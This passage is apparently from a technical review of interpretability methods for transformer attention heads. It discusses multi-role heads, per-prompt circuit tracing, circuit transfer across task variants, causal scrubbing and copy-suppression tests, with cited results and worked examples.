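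The head's attention was harder to interpret on ordinary text. In one of its strongest examples, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the "a" in a phrase about having "a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written Zambian features at the "a". A reader could not have guessed from the tokens that the later head was responding to those features.

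When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Same-set suppression predicts both drops, but the median across the 51 other African countries was also only 0.27. In log-odds, which track the score for "a" relative to the other tokens, about two-thirds of the fall from Ivory Coast to Zambia also occurs with a typical other country. So suppression explains part of the change, and something else about "Ivory Coast" explains more.

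Luger and colleagues also found that many of the head's examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. They think they have isolated one part of what the head does.

An ablation study would have had no obvious starting point here. A researcher going by the place names would probably have chosen a task such as matching cities to countries. If removing the head made little difference, or even helped, they would have moved on. But Luger and colleagues show only where the head attends, not that any prediction depends on it.

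### How many heads have several roles?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the heads' outputs joined end to end, just before the output matrix. Each feature's direction therefore has twelve slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total:

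$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\| d_{i,k} \|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \| d_{i,j} \|}$$

For each head, they took the ten features with the largest shares and read the texts that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, seemed to do at least two different things.

They checked one of these with an ablation. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. On a set of prompts for each task, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. Ablation worked well here because they already knew from the features which two tasks to test.

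Reading heads across many prompts can also distinguish ones that look redundant. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. The features of one suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens to fire, while the other needs only one. Kissane and colleagues tested this on real text by changing one token so that only one match remained. The first head's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's stayed at 0.43.

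The 90% figure is an estimate from one small model, and it could be too high or too low. A head whose top ten features are related may have other roles further down the list, which the method would miss. The method could also count one general role as several if its features look unrelated. The answer-selection head, for example, uses different features for quizzes, sentiment and dialogue, and the method might well have counted these as three roles.

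### What the strongest examples hide

Reading the top examples is quick, but they are a biased sample. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron for which the sentences that activated it most strongly seemed to share a theme related to song titles. In a different set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons changed in the same way. The paper recommends testing any description on more than one dataset. This advice also matters for public tools such as HeadVis, because Lin and Chanin generated all its pages from a single collection of text.

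*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests another cause. Looking only at inputs that activate a neuron tests whether those inputs fit the description, which the paper calls recall. It doesn't test whether the neuron activates on other inputs that fit. The description "contains a noun" would pass the first test for almost any neuron. A researcher studying an attention head should also collect other inputs that fit the description and check whether the head activates on them.

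If a head has several roles, a list of its strongest firings can miss the most common one. Suppose one behaviour produces weights above 0.9 but accounts for only 1% of firings, while another produces weights around 0.7 and accounts for the rest. A list of the 20 strongest firings would contain only the rare behaviour, provided the text includes at least 20 cases of it. The HeadVis code reduces this bias by sampling texts from each tenth of the activation range. Even so, someone who reads 20 examples from one of these groups has an 82% chance of missing a behaviour that makes up 1% of it.

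People also readily see patterns that aren't there, and they can miss real ones. In the line-breaking study, researchers found dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Browsing examples didn't distinguish them, and their roles became clear only on artificial texts with controlled line lengths. But the researchers had needed the features to get that far. An earlier attempt with simple probes and patching went badly because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for, or that the model stores the line width only at line breaks.

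### What attributions miss

An attribution explains one pair of tokens and doesn't give a rule for other inputs. When the line-width head was tested on years, its attributions paired "the current token is 1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a cut-off that neither the examples nor the attributions had indicated.

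Attributions also leave out competition between keys. In the invented poem, the line break after "dream" had a score of 7 and got 92% of the attention. If the first token scored 9 instead of 0, that share would fall to 12%, but the line break's attribution would not change. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher. Luger and colleagues have examined only single pairs, so they would not see such a rule. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, including the effects of features that lower them, but someone still has to search the results by hand.

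A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. Jermyn and colleagues trained features to reproduce the attention layers of an 18-layer model. When each feature could use only one head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active to reach the same accuracy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into small parts that they could remove separately. The parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads, including those that attend to the previous token.

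Luger and colleagues agree that some behaviours are probably spread across heads, but they say they have no confirmed example from a real large model of a behaviour that is obscure in each head but clear when several heads are studied together. The line-breaking heads aren't an example, because each one makes sense by itself.

### Tools and labour

| Step | What the software needs | What the researcher does |
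|---|---|---|
| Choose a head | One pass of the model over a collection of text, saving attention weights | Picks a head that is extreme on some score |
| Read its firings | The same saved weights | Reads strong and weak examples |
| Group the activations | Saved queries, keys and outputs | Checks whether the groups match the behaviours |
| Attribute scores to features | A trained sparse dictionary for the model | Reads the labels of the largest pairs |
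| Test a guess | The model and its tokenizer | Writes prompts on which rival descriptions disagree |

The first two steps need little setup, and none for the models on Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin provide a finder that ranks a model's heads by scores such as induction, and the records are free to download. For other models, researchers can use the code from Luger and colleagues. The programs that create the records are outlines for the user to complete, preferably with an AI coding assistant. Once the records exist, the display works without a running model. Anthropic does not maintain the code.

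Attribution is the most demanding step. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, and training a similar one is a large project. Public dictionaries exist for many open models, though often for only one layer.

The reading takes the most human time. Luger and colleagues say that a few hours with an open model are often enough to find an interesting head, but covering a whole model takes much longer. At ten features per head, a researcher would have to read 1,440 entries for GPT-2 small and 10,240 for Llama-3-8B. This would give only a first description of each head, and the researcher would still have to write the prompts that test it.

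## Do all prompts for one task use the same mechanism?

A head that does several unrelated jobs in ordinary text may also do different jobs on different prompts for one task. The average effect of ablating the head still measures how much performance falls on that set of prompts. But the average describes how the model does the task only if the model handles the prompts in much the same way.

Suppose a model uses head P to complete sentences like the Mary and John one when the right name comes first, and head Q when it comes second. Head R helps a little on every prompt. The table gives made-up values for the drop in logit difference.

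| Head removed | Right name first | Right name second | Average over equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Q | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| R | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

P and Q never contribute to the same prompt, and removing either one doesn't lower the logit difference by 1.5 on any single prompt. The averages alone suggest that all three heads contribute about equally to every prompt. Removing P and Q together wouldn't reveal the split either, because the average would fall by 3, just as it would if each added 1.5 on every prompt.

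The averages also depend on the mix of prompts. If the right name comes first in 90% of them, P's average rises to 2.7 and Q's falls to 0.3. A researcher might then leave Q out of the circuit, although the model relies on it for one prompt in ten.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) build a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method, ACC++, revises an earlier one called attention-causal communication. They use the activations from a single run of the model to work out why each head attended where it did.

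A head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, is $x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j$, where $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, turns this into a sum of simpler terms:

$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

In GPT-2 small, $r$ is 64. Each term is a separate channel with strength $\sigma_k$. It multiplies the component of the current token's vector along one direction, $u_k$, by the component of the other token's vector along a matching direction, $v_k$. ACC++ adjusts the token vectors for bias terms and word-order information so that one $\Omega$ per head is enough.

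The procedure has seven steps.

1. Start with the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. For each head among them, take the current token $i$ and the token $s$ that it attends to.
2. Split $x_i$ into the outputs of the token embedding and of every earlier head and MLP.
3. Project each output onto each $u_k$. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are about 7,500.
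4. Score each candidate by its effect on the head's attention to $s$.
5. Remove candidates, starting with the highest score, and recompute the attention after each one. Stop when the weight on $s$ falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend to $s$.
6. Do the same for the attended side with the directions $v_k$, removing each candidate from every token that the head could attend to.
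7. Look up which component wrote each signal. If it was a head, repeat the steps for that head, and continue until there are no heads left to explain.

For step 4, let $c_{mj}$ be the amount that candidate $m$ adds to the score for token $j$. ACC++ raises all the scores gradually from zero to their real values. If $p_j(t)$ is the attention to token $j$ at stage $t$, the importance of candidate $m$ is

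$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{ms} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{mj}\Big)\,dt$$

The bracket compares how much the candidate adds to the score of $s$ with how much it adds to the scores of all tokens on average, so a candidate that raises every score equally gets a value of zero. This comparison accounts for competition between tokens, which QK attribution leaves out.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, which is 2.5 times the weight $s$ would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 15 tokens, the threshold is 0.17. Franco and colleagues chose it from the overall distribution of attention weights and acknowledge that it is a heuristic.

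The removals in step 5 are calculations on saved activations, so they show that the head would have stopped attending to $s$, but not that the model's answer would have changed. In separate tests, removing these signals from the running model affected IOI performance much more than removing random ones. ACC++ doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a signal, so each path ends when it reaches an MLP.

### Prompt families in three models

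To compare prompts, Franco and colleagues list the connections in each circuit and the direction each connection uses. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their lists. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest groups.

They generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced the ones the model answered correctly. In the ABBA order, the correct name comes first ("When Mary and John went out, John gave"). In the BABA order, it comes second ("When John and Mary went out, John gave").

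GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups based on wording, mostly regardless of name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits tended somewhat to separate by name order, but several groups mixed both name orders and different wordings. The right way to divide the prompts therefore depends on the model. A researcher who balanced only the name orders would have missed the main division in Pythia-160M.

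In GPT-2, head 9 of layer 9, written (9,9), is one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, and it appears in the typical circuit for both orders. But the signals it uses are quite different in the two orders. Their cosine similarity between orders is negative on the attending side and near zero on the attended side.

A language model described these signals based on texts in which they were strong. For the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", which makes (9,9) attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first in the pair, so this method would pick the wrong person. The signals there seem to mark more general parallels in sentence structure.

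These descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. In a larger automated test, a description counted as valid if a second model matched it to the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than to random ones. Descriptions passed for only 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The difference in the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions.

Conversely, different heads in the typical circuits sometimes receive much the same signal. For example, the signals that guide head (3,2) in BABA closely match those that guide head (4,7) in ABBA. Someone who compares two prompts only by listing their heads can therefore miss a difference or find one that hardly matters.

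Prompts in separate groups can still use similar algorithms. Franco and colleagues compared two of Pythia's groups, one for people "working at the store" and one for people "commuting to the station", and found very similar circuits. The main difference was that the model used one head a second time for the second wording, where "to" occurs twice, to tell the two occurrences apart.

If the account of GPT-2 is right, removing (9,9) should reduce performance in both name orders, so an average over both would be reasonable for that head. Removing the four heads that mark the second item should mainly reduce performance on BABA prompts, so an average would understate their importance on those prompts.

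### Does a circuit transfer to other versions of the task?

Most automated searches for circuits average too. They estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates and keep the connections that score highest. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms.

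They deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and *entity binding*. In entity binding, the prompt lists some objects with the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept the top 5% of connections and replaced the rest with activations from an altered prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than replacing everything.

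| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. It mostly combines the two circuits, with 15% of its connections appearing only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a set of prompts is therefore not evidence that the model handles them all in the same way. A mixed circuit does not always work for both tasks, though. With EAP, a cruder method of estimating importance, the mixed circuit for these two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

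Rai and colleagues then studied variation within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The IOI variants, for example, included one with three people, one in the passive voice, and one with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in one respect, across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

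A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, and the gap was too large to be due to chance differences between samples of test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
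| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median overlap of connections (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both circuits transferred in only 32% of pairs. If we count each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded.

A circuit could also fail on a variant while recovering nearly as much as the variant's own circuit, because the margin for chance was 5.6 percentage points for the median variant and as little as 1.3 for one addition variant. Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for entity-binding questions about the first item in a list of eight scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last item.

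When only one circuit transfers, the two variants may still share a mechanism. In Llama, the circuit for adding three numbers also works for two, but the circuit for two numbers doesn't work for three. We would expect this if the longer sum needs everything the shorter one does and more. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs in the last column as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

Even in those seven, the circuits had a lot in common. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 share about 62% of their connections. For the pairs where both circuits transfer, the figure is about 70%. Overlap differs little between two-way and one-way transfer, so it is a poor substitute for testing whether the circuits transfer. To interpret these figures, we would also want to know how much two circuits found from separate samples of the *same* variant overlap.

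The position results in Qwen look more like a gradual change than a switch between two mechanisms. Circuits for neighbouring positions had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, and similarity fell steadily as the positions got further apart, reaching 0.41 between the first and last.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts by which connections matter on each one, then finding one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs, this separated the variants well without using their labels. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in clusters where one variant dominated, compared with 50% for random assignment.

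However, the researchers had to set the number of clusters by hand because the automatic method produced too many. The circuits for different clusters clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses.

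### Heads that describe the task

There is also evidence that very different prompts use the same heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". (This is a different team from the one that studied abstract rules in Llama3-70B.)

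Yang and colleagues converted each head's output into the vocabulary tokens it promotes most. Some heads, which they call *lexical task heads*, promoted words for the task instead of the answer. For example, head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted "cities" and its equivalents on capital-city prompts, whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. On questions about which company makes a product, the same head promoted "companies". Across 17 tasks, instruction prompts and example prompts shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads.

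The definition is lenient, since a head qualifies for a style of prompt if its top ten tokens include a word from a list for the task on at least 10% of the prompts. A head could therefore count as common to both styles while describing the task on only a tenth of the prompts in each. The comparison also included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Yang and colleagues found stronger support in a patching experiment. They took the heads' average outputs on one style of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts, such as "Japan:", that the model had answered wrongly. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

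They explain differences between prompts mainly by how strongly the lexical task heads act. Correct answers went with more active heads and larger outputs. Inserting scaled-up outputs from successful prompts also corrected some failures. On this account, two wordings can give very different accuracy while using the same heads.

But the same two styles look different if we study another kind of head. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that function vectors for instructions and for examples come from mostly different heads. So even comparing whole heads can give either answer, depending on which heads a researcher selects.

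### Do the studies disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the studies compare. The 73% figure is for whole heads, the transfer study compares connections, and ACC++ compares connections together with the directions they use. Franco and colleagues clustered the same IOI circuits at all three levels of detail, and the groups became more distinct with finer detail. They also traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same heads and MLPs appeared in all four languages, but the signals differed enough to group the prompts partly by language. Li and Subramani's results for whole components and single neurons, described earlier, similarly depend on the level of detail.

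The difference in level doesn't explain everything. In the transfer failures, a circuit that works on one variant of a task does worse on another, so the difference is in behaviour. Those failures also come from other tasks. A more detailed description isn't always more accurate, either. With enough detail, every prompt has its own circuit, and a signal just above the cut-off on one prompt and just below it on the next counts as a difference.

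For an ablation, it is useful to compare prompts at the level of the component the researcher removes. If removing a whole head does similar damage on every kind of prompt, the researcher can reasonably average the damage, even when different signals direct the head. If the damage varies between kinds of prompt, the researcher should report each kind separately. Neither result would show that the head works the same way on every prompt.

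### A head intervention that worked in three domains

An attempt to repeat a published result shows how an average can mislead. In 2024 Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with the true answer, "Apple", or with the copied word, "Google". They reported that changing two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

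They used the word "ablation" for multiplying the two heads' attention from the last token to the false answer by five, not for removing the heads. The two heads seem to act like the copy-suppression heads described earlier, so more attention to the false answer makes the model less likely to copy it.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a similar overall rise, from 5% to 46%. They then sorted the original 10,000 prompts by subject and found that over half were about cars or computers. After the change, true answers outnumbered copied ones in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. In every other category, GPT-2 still mostly copied the false answer, so the overall 46% described neither group well.

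Dotsinski and colleagues suggest a reason. Almost all the car and computer prompts ask which company makes a product, and the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Prompts about the arts more often ask for a celebrity's nationality or a film's original language, which the name or title doesn't reveal.

They conclude that prompts from different domains activate different heads. The leading heads did differ slightly between domains, but the same two heads could also have been responsible in every domain. By holding back the copied word, they may do enough when the true answer is already in the prompt, but too little when GPT-2 has to recall it. Removing the heads separately in each domain would help decide between these explanations.

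The effect of the change also depended on the prompt's wording. With "Review" instead of "Redefine" at the start, the change raised the share of true answers from 2% to 31%. With "Validate", the share rose from 6% to 50%. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, the share was already 50% before the change and rose to 94%. The 94% figure is misleading because it excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, those for which the model no longer gave either answer. As a share of all the prompts, true answers rose only to 64%.

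Dotsinski and colleagues also tried a second set of questions, but only 228 prompts were suitable, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about separate domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting two heads by the same factor raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

### The cost of tracing and of sweeping

ACC++ is slower than "a single run" suggests, because the calculations after the run take most of the time. Tracing one prompt took 5–10 seconds for GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M on a 28-core processor, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on an Nvidia A100. At these speeds, 3,000 prompts would take one machine roughly four to eight hours for GPT-2 small and 50 hours for Gemma.

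Removing each of GPT-2's 144 heads on the same number of prompts would take perhaps half an hour at the speed of Huang's sweep, although the hardware and prompts differ. The comparison reverses for connections, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them in the graph that Rai and colleagues use, and removing each one requires its own run. Those runs would take nearly two minutes per prompt at Huang's speed, and the larger models have about a million connections.

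Describing the signals in words takes far more computing time than tracing them. Franco and colleagues needed about five days on four Nvidia L40S processors to describe and score some 51,000 signals from a sample of 100 prompts.

A head sweep can provide a first check for prompt families with almost no extra computation, since it already measures the effect of every head on every prompt. The researcher only has to save these effects before averaging them and compare them by wording, name order or subject. This would reveal the split between P and Q in the invented example, but it would probably miss the change in signals at head (9,9), because GPT-2 seems to use that head for both name orders.

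## Can readings from individual prompts survive an ablation test?

A prompt family, a traced signal or a list of firings only describes what a model did. To test such a description causally, a researcher can turn it into a claim about what does *not* matter. If an induction head only matches the current token and copies what followed it, the researcher should be able to replace everything else that reaches the head without doing harm. The test replaces all of that, keeps the part in the description, and measures how much of the head's contribution survives:

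$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{kept}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, measured with the head removed, with only the described part kept, and with the model intact. A score of 100% means the described part is enough to restore the original loss, and 0% means keeping only that part gives the same loss as removing the whole head. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Faithfulness tests apply the same idea to whole circuits.

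### Causal scrubbing on induction heads

Chan and colleagues called their 2022 version of this test *causal scrubbing*. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant input with the corresponding input from another text, so it is a form of resample ablation.

The method's developers tried it on a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. They measured the loss on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to help more than knowing which words usually go together. The loss was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on another text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 gap.

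The standard account of induction comes down to three claims:

- The head's query depends only on the current token.
- Its key depends only on the output of a first-layer head that copies information from the previous token.
- Its value depends only on the token it attends to.

To test the first claim, the researchers computed the query from the current token's real embedding but took the first attention layer's contribution from the other text. They tested the other two claims in a similar way, then tested all three together. They revised the description four times.

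| What the test kept | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also what the other first-layer heads copy from the same tokens, with attention patterns from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads in full | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
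| As in the third row, but with three first-layer heads treated as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores, so three claims that each look fairly accurate can together form a poor description.

In the third row, the head can match more than one token, which fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that one induction head in GPT-2 small needs at least two matches. The last two rows came from examining attention on individual texts. In one passage, a first-layer head attended from "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic". When its attention is averaged over many texts, the same head seems to attend mostly to the current token and only slightly to each of the others, because earlier copies can be anywhere. Using its attention pattern from another text therefore put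 weight on the wrong words.

Running these heads normally raised the joint score to 91% but didn't explain what they do. The last description is more specific. It treats three of the heads as if they attended only to the current token, and it still recovered 86%. The input to a first-layer head is just the token embeddings, so attending to another copy of a word produces the same output as attending to the word itself.

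The 91% description explains less, even though it scores higher. A researcher could score 100% by treating everything as relevant but would learn nothing, so a score means little unless the researcher also states what the test kept.

### Keeping only copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, designed a similar test for head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7) in GPT-2 small. They first ablated the head on web text and read a sample from the 5% of tokens where it had the largest effect. These tokens accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss.

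In 80% of the sample, earlier layers favoured a word that had already appeared, and the head attended to that word and lowered its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, copy suppression, contributes to self-repair in the IOI task.

To test whether the head does much else, McDougall and colleagues passed its output through two filters.

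1. Rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model already predicts each one as the next token. Keep what the head copies from the top 5%, and replace the rest with means.
2. From each token, keep only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit.

They measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with mean ablation of the head's direct effect as the baseline. Both filters together preserved 76.9% of the effect, while the first alone preserved 95.2% and the second alone 81.1%. On the 1% of tokens where ablation changed the predictions most, both filters together preserved 88.1%.

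The score was 82% when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average size of the change, ignoring its sign. The two differ because L10H7 makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improves.

In an invented example, removing a head raises the loss by 0.50 nats on one token and lowers it by 0.40 on another, an average change of +0.05. Keeping only the described behaviour reduces the changes to +0.21 and −0.20, an average of +0.005. The average absolute change falls from 0.45 to 0.205, so the description explains about 54% of the effect on individual tokens. The signed average would put this at 90%, because the increase and decrease largely cancel.

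McDougall and colleagues also applied their filters to the other heads in the last three layers. Many of these scored above 50%, although they are not known to suppress copying. L10H7 had the highest score, 76.9%, but it led these heads by less than 27 points.

The first filter also uses the head's real attention to every token that passes, so it doesn't test whether the description predicts *how strongly* the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier word, they recovered 25%. They recovered 61% when they also included related forms such as "pier" and "Pier" and fitted two adjustment numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

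The description therefore predicts well what L10H7 does to a word it attends to, but predicts less well when the head attends and how strongly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Removing one signal from five heads

More recently, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) also ran the test in the opposite direction in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, removing only the described signal and keeping everything else. They found the signal by comparing each head's output with what its average behaviour would predict.

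Take the text "October was cold". For each head in GPT-2 small, they measured how much attention "was" gives to "October" on average when "October" is present, and what the head copies from "October" on average. With the same averages for every pair of common tokens, they could predict the head's output in any text:

$$\hat{z} = \sum_{t} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}\,\mu_t$$

Here $s$ is the current token and the sums run over the tokens present (the full version accounts for repeated tokens). $W_{st}$ is the average attention from $s$ to $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the average content copied from $t$. Adler and colleagues call this prediction the head's *mean field*. It ignores word order, so a large gap between the prediction and the real output suggests the head is responding to something specific to the context.

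A head with a small gap can still be important. Some heads that always attend to the previous token rank near the bottom because their average output follows from which words usually occur together, but induction heads depend on them.

Five of the seven heads with the largest gaps write information about position in the text. When the current token is held fixed, 61–67% of the variation in their output is a linear function of the position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token's embedding before the first layer.

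Three of the five heads attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text, at 90–100% of positions. The content they copy from it is always the same, but the amount of attention rises or falls steadily through the text, so the output changes with position. The measure of firing $F_i$ leaves out sinks, so these heads would look dormant to a researcher who saved only firings, and that researcher would have missed this signal.

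GPT-2's original position vector might make the second signal redundant. To check, Adler and colleagues left that vector in place and deleted the second signal from the five heads' outputs by removing a 20-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional space. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats on average, compared with 0.0003 and 0.0011 nats for two controls, so later layers use the second signal too. The paper describes the effect as 38 times the controls, but this matches only the smaller control; the effect is about 11 times the larger one. The test removed the signal from all five heads at once, so it doesn't show that each head is needed.

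### What the average cost leaves out

Adler and colleagues also broke down the average increase in loss by token type. It was 0.028 nats for numbers and slightly below zero for subword continuations, the later pieces of words split into several tokens.

The signal is therefore more useful for some predictions than for others. Removing it hurts predictions of numbers more than twice as much as average, but the model completes split words about as well without it. A plausible explanation is that the next piece of a word depends mostly on the pieces just before it, whereas a number in a list may depend on how far into the text it appears. The breakdown doesn't test this explanation.

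Most of the damage could still fall on tokens other than numbers. If 4% of tokens were numbers, they would contribute 0.04 × 0.028 ≈ 0.0011 nats, about a tenth of the average damage.

The figure for numbers also averages over dates, prices, list items and page references, so it could hide similar differences.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes this kind of comparison easier by repeating a block of random tokens, so that induction can help only in the second block. GPT-2's loss was 12.56 nats on the first block and 0.25 on the second. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace that carries position raised these losses to 12.84 and 11.89. The model lost over 90% of its gain from repetition, with little damage to its other predictions.

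The result was less clean in the Pythia models, where the deletion also raised the loss on the first block by 2.8–4.0 nats. In GPT-Neo-125M, even random two-dimensional deletions removed 60–98% of the gain from repetition. The paper leaves that model out of the comparison because almost any deletion of this size would have seemed to confirm the description.

### When attention predicts a rule that ablation doesn't confirm

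Researchers can also test a reading without intervening on the model, by using it to predict what the model will do on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of test with ablation.

They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Each training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. Under the *equal-count* rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the *nested* rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the equal-count rule, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

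Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention marks the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, which breaks the nested rule. *Violation-detecting* heads attend to these positions. *Sign-matching* heads attend to them only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones in the whole string, and otherwise attend to the remaining brackets.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with either kind of head on familiar strings favoured the nested rule on new strings. But only 68% of the models that favoured the nested rule had such a head, so the absence of a head is less informative than its presence.

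Much of this could come from the training settings, which strongly affect which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranks a random nested-rule model above a random other model, where guessing would score 0.50. On held-out models, a predictor using only the settings scored 0.95, and one using the heads scored 0.85. When the held-out models came from a combination of settings not used in fitting, the scores fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads.

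For the ablation, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nested rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so these heads seemed to suppress the rule they were associated with. Doing this to one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it depends on Li and colleagues sorting the heads by their behaviour on the *new* strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings change type and consistently attend to violations on new ones. When heads are sorted on familiar strings, which is the information available for a forecast, ablating either type tends to reduce use of the nested rule. The heads whose behaviour forecasts use of the rule are therefore not quite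 the same group as the heads that suppress it.

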